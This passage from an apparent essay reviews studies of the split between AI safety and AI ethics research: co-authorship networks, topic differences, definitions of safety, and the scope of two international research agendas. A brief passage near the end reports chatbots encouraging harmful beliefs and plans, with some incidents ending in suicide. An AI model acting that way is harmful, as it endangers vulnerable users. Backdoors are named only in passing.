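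Roytburg and Miller measured the separation by looking at who writes papers with whom. They found that among 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their collection, 83 percent of co-author links joined people on the same side, and they call this structure "deeply insular".

Their method produces part of this result automatically. They labelled authors by the safety and ethics keywords in their papers, and a joint paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it, so co-authors tend to get similar labels. An author with only safety papers can't have written one with an author who has only ethics papers, because the joint paper would count towards both authors' labels. Every link between the two groups must therefore involve someone with a mixed record.

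Those people are also more common than the 83 percent suggests. Roytburg and Miller found that 51 percent of authors had mixed records. Some of them may have little interest in one of the two fields, because a single stray keyword makes a record mixed. But it is hard to describe a field as two closed camps if half its regular authors have at least a little of both in their work.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the sides depends on very few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, accounted for 58 percent of these chains. But the figure was still 53 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few researchers have very many co-authors, not because of the split between safety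 and ethics.

In their most convincing, though less dramatic, result, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were connected through five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were assigned at random. The two groups seem to be further apart than chance would put them, but not enormously so.

It is also unclear who is on the safety side. Silva and Oduro agreed with 81 percent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but rejected most of their safety labels. The results therefore provide little evidence about the isolation of people who work on catastrophic risks, the group Gebru was criticising.

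### Two vocabularies

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the topics of AI safety and AI ethics papers. For ethics, they used all 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES, the two main ethics conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they collected 1,780 papers from an earlier review and the websites of 35 labs and researchers.

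Only the ethics papers contained much discussion of racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition or people's ability to challenge an automated decision. Only the safety papers covered catastrophic risks or backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Some of this difference was inevitable, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the papers by source.

The fields also share many problems, including how to test AI systems, govern them and teach them human values. Researchers in both fields want to know why a model gives a particular answer, but for different purposes. An ethics researcher might ask whether someone who was refused a loan gets an explanation they can act on. A safety researcher is more likely to look inside the model for a way to monitor or control it.

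AI ethics covers job automation to some extent, as it gives much more attention than AI safety to the current effects of AI on working conditions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not mention autonomous weapons among their examples of concerns particular to either field. If neither community regards these weapons as its subject, they can easily be left to campaigners and scholars of war.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to rate how much each paper engaged with the other field and combined that field's ideas with those of its own field.

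| Relation to the other field | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | 3,373 | 95.4% |
| Puts the two sets of concerns side by side | 72 | 2.0% |
| Tries to combine them | 59 | 1.7% |
| Rejects the other field's approach | 32 | 0.9% |

The 95.4 percent figure overstates how often researchers refuse to engage with the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but they also count papers that simply discuss something else, such as a better way to detect backdoors. About a quarter of the ethics papers and 40 percent of the safety papers did refer to the other field, mostly in passing.

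The ratings are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.38 for the two scales. They then read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, and the kappas rose to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures partly reflect the influence of the model's reasons on their ratings.

Open hostility is rare, at least in papers. It appears in 1.5 percent of ethics papers and 0.3 percent of safety papers. Some of the hostile ethics papers argue that fears of losing control of AI assume the systems work much better than they often do.

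The two fields meet most often over human values. About a third of the hostile papers, and a similar share of those that combine the fields, deal with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. A safety researcher may have a method for training a model to follow people's preferences, and an ethics researcher will ask whose preferences. Technical work on attacks gives the two sides less to argue about and apparently less to discuss. None of the 91 papers that are hostile or combine the fields deals with protecting models against attacks, although a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

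### Should "safety" cover all these harms?

One way to end the split would be to define safety more broadly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that closely associating safety with existential risk puts off researchers who want safe AI but doubt the catastrophic predictions, misleads the public about what the field does, and may turn people who reject those predictions against safety measures in general.

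Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh support their case with a review of 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, selected from nearly 2,800 candidates. The largest group was about noisy data and unusual inputs, such as a blurred photograph that a model misclassifies. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour by AI systems and included the few papers on existential risk. They conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

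Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's search made this result likely. They looked for papers with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard term in work on noisy data. They mostly left out preprints and the web forums where people who worry about existential risk often publish, and they stopped searching in November 2023. The review shows a large body of ordinary safety engineering for AI, but it can't be used to measure how much work there was on catastrophes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say they don't want to diminish the importance of existential risk.

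In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss an even wider definition, under which safety research is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find it simple and appealing, although it conflicts with how many people in the field talk. Under this definition, studies of how to limit autonomous weapons and how to protect workers from automation would both be safety research.

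People who work on catastrophic risks raise the serious objection that a wide definition of safety makes it easy to neglect their problem without anyone noticing. Suppose a company promises that a tenth of its researchers will work on safety. If safety means preventing loss of control, keeping the promise is expensive and the research may never help sell anything. If it means preventing any harm, the company can assign all of these researchers to make its chatbot more polite and accurate, which it wanted to do anyway. Something like this happened to OpenAI's pledge of computing power.

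The same thing can happen when people count papers. A funder who hears that about 12 percent of papers at the main conferences concern safety might decide that the field has enough support, without learning that the share was half that under a narrow definition of safety.

The objection is strong when a definition decides who gets money or whether someone has kept a promise. It is a much weaker reason for safety and ethics researchers to avoid each other, since they can attend the same conference and keep separate budgets. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) accept part of the objection, noting that separate communities can follow independent lines of research that a forced merger might dilute. They recommend that the two communities cooperate on shared problems without merging.

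A narrow definition of safety can also lead to the neglect of autonomous weapons and job automation. If safety researchers leave these subjects to ethics researchers, and ethics researchers concentrate on discrimination and unfair decisions, fewer people may work on them than either community would think right.

### What two international agendas include

Governments and scientists also choose which risks to cover when they write agendas for the field. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues published the second *International AI Safety Report*, which has a section on the labour market but none on autonomous weapons. They expect AI to automate a wide range of office and other knowledge work. They found no effect so far on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

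The International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. It concentrates on frontier risks because the evidence there is thinnest, so governments most need help judging it. It leaves the subjects dropped after the 2025 edition to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel.

Bengio and colleagues don't explain why their report leaves out autonomous weapons in particular. Its focus on general-purpose AI may be part of the reason, because many weapons use specialised software that only has to recognise and follow a target. But this reason has become less convincing. The month the report came out, Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing publicly about whether the military could use Claude, a general-purpose model, in fully autonomous weapons.

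The other document, the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), sets out the technical research its contributors consider most urgent. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, many of them at a meeting in Singapore in May.

Their scope is narrower still. They exclude research on specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, and on policy, which rules out most work on treaties or unemployment insurance. They also emphasise research on which rival companies and countries can cooperate without giving up much, as competing aircraft manufacturers do when they share information about accidents. Autonomous weapons fit this approach badly, because an army may not want its rivals to know how well its weapons work. However, the contributors don't give this as a reason for leaving these weapons out.

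The contributors sort their priorities into seven policy areas, none of which is employment or autonomous weapons, but they mention both subjects elsewhere. They list labour among the topics for field tests, with inequality, privacy and education. In a passage on evaluation, they also propose some useful research on weapons, recommending simulations to find out whether general-purpose vision models could let many more people use and misuse autonomous drones.

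Mental health has its own area, shared with consumer protection, although Chalkidis and Søgaard found few papers on it in 2025. The contributors point to serious incidents in which chatbots encouraged harmful beliefs and plans. Some of these incidents ended in suicide. This gives some support to the idea that researchers start studying a harm once they can see it. Discouragingly, it also suggests that they may not study autonomous weapons until after an accident or a massacre.

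One of the seven areas is called "AI agents in the economy", but it is about making AI agents reliable and secure. The contributors see unreliability as one of the main reasons companies don't use agents, so they present this research as helping innovation as well as safety. If it succeeds, this part of the safety agenda will probably speed up job automation.
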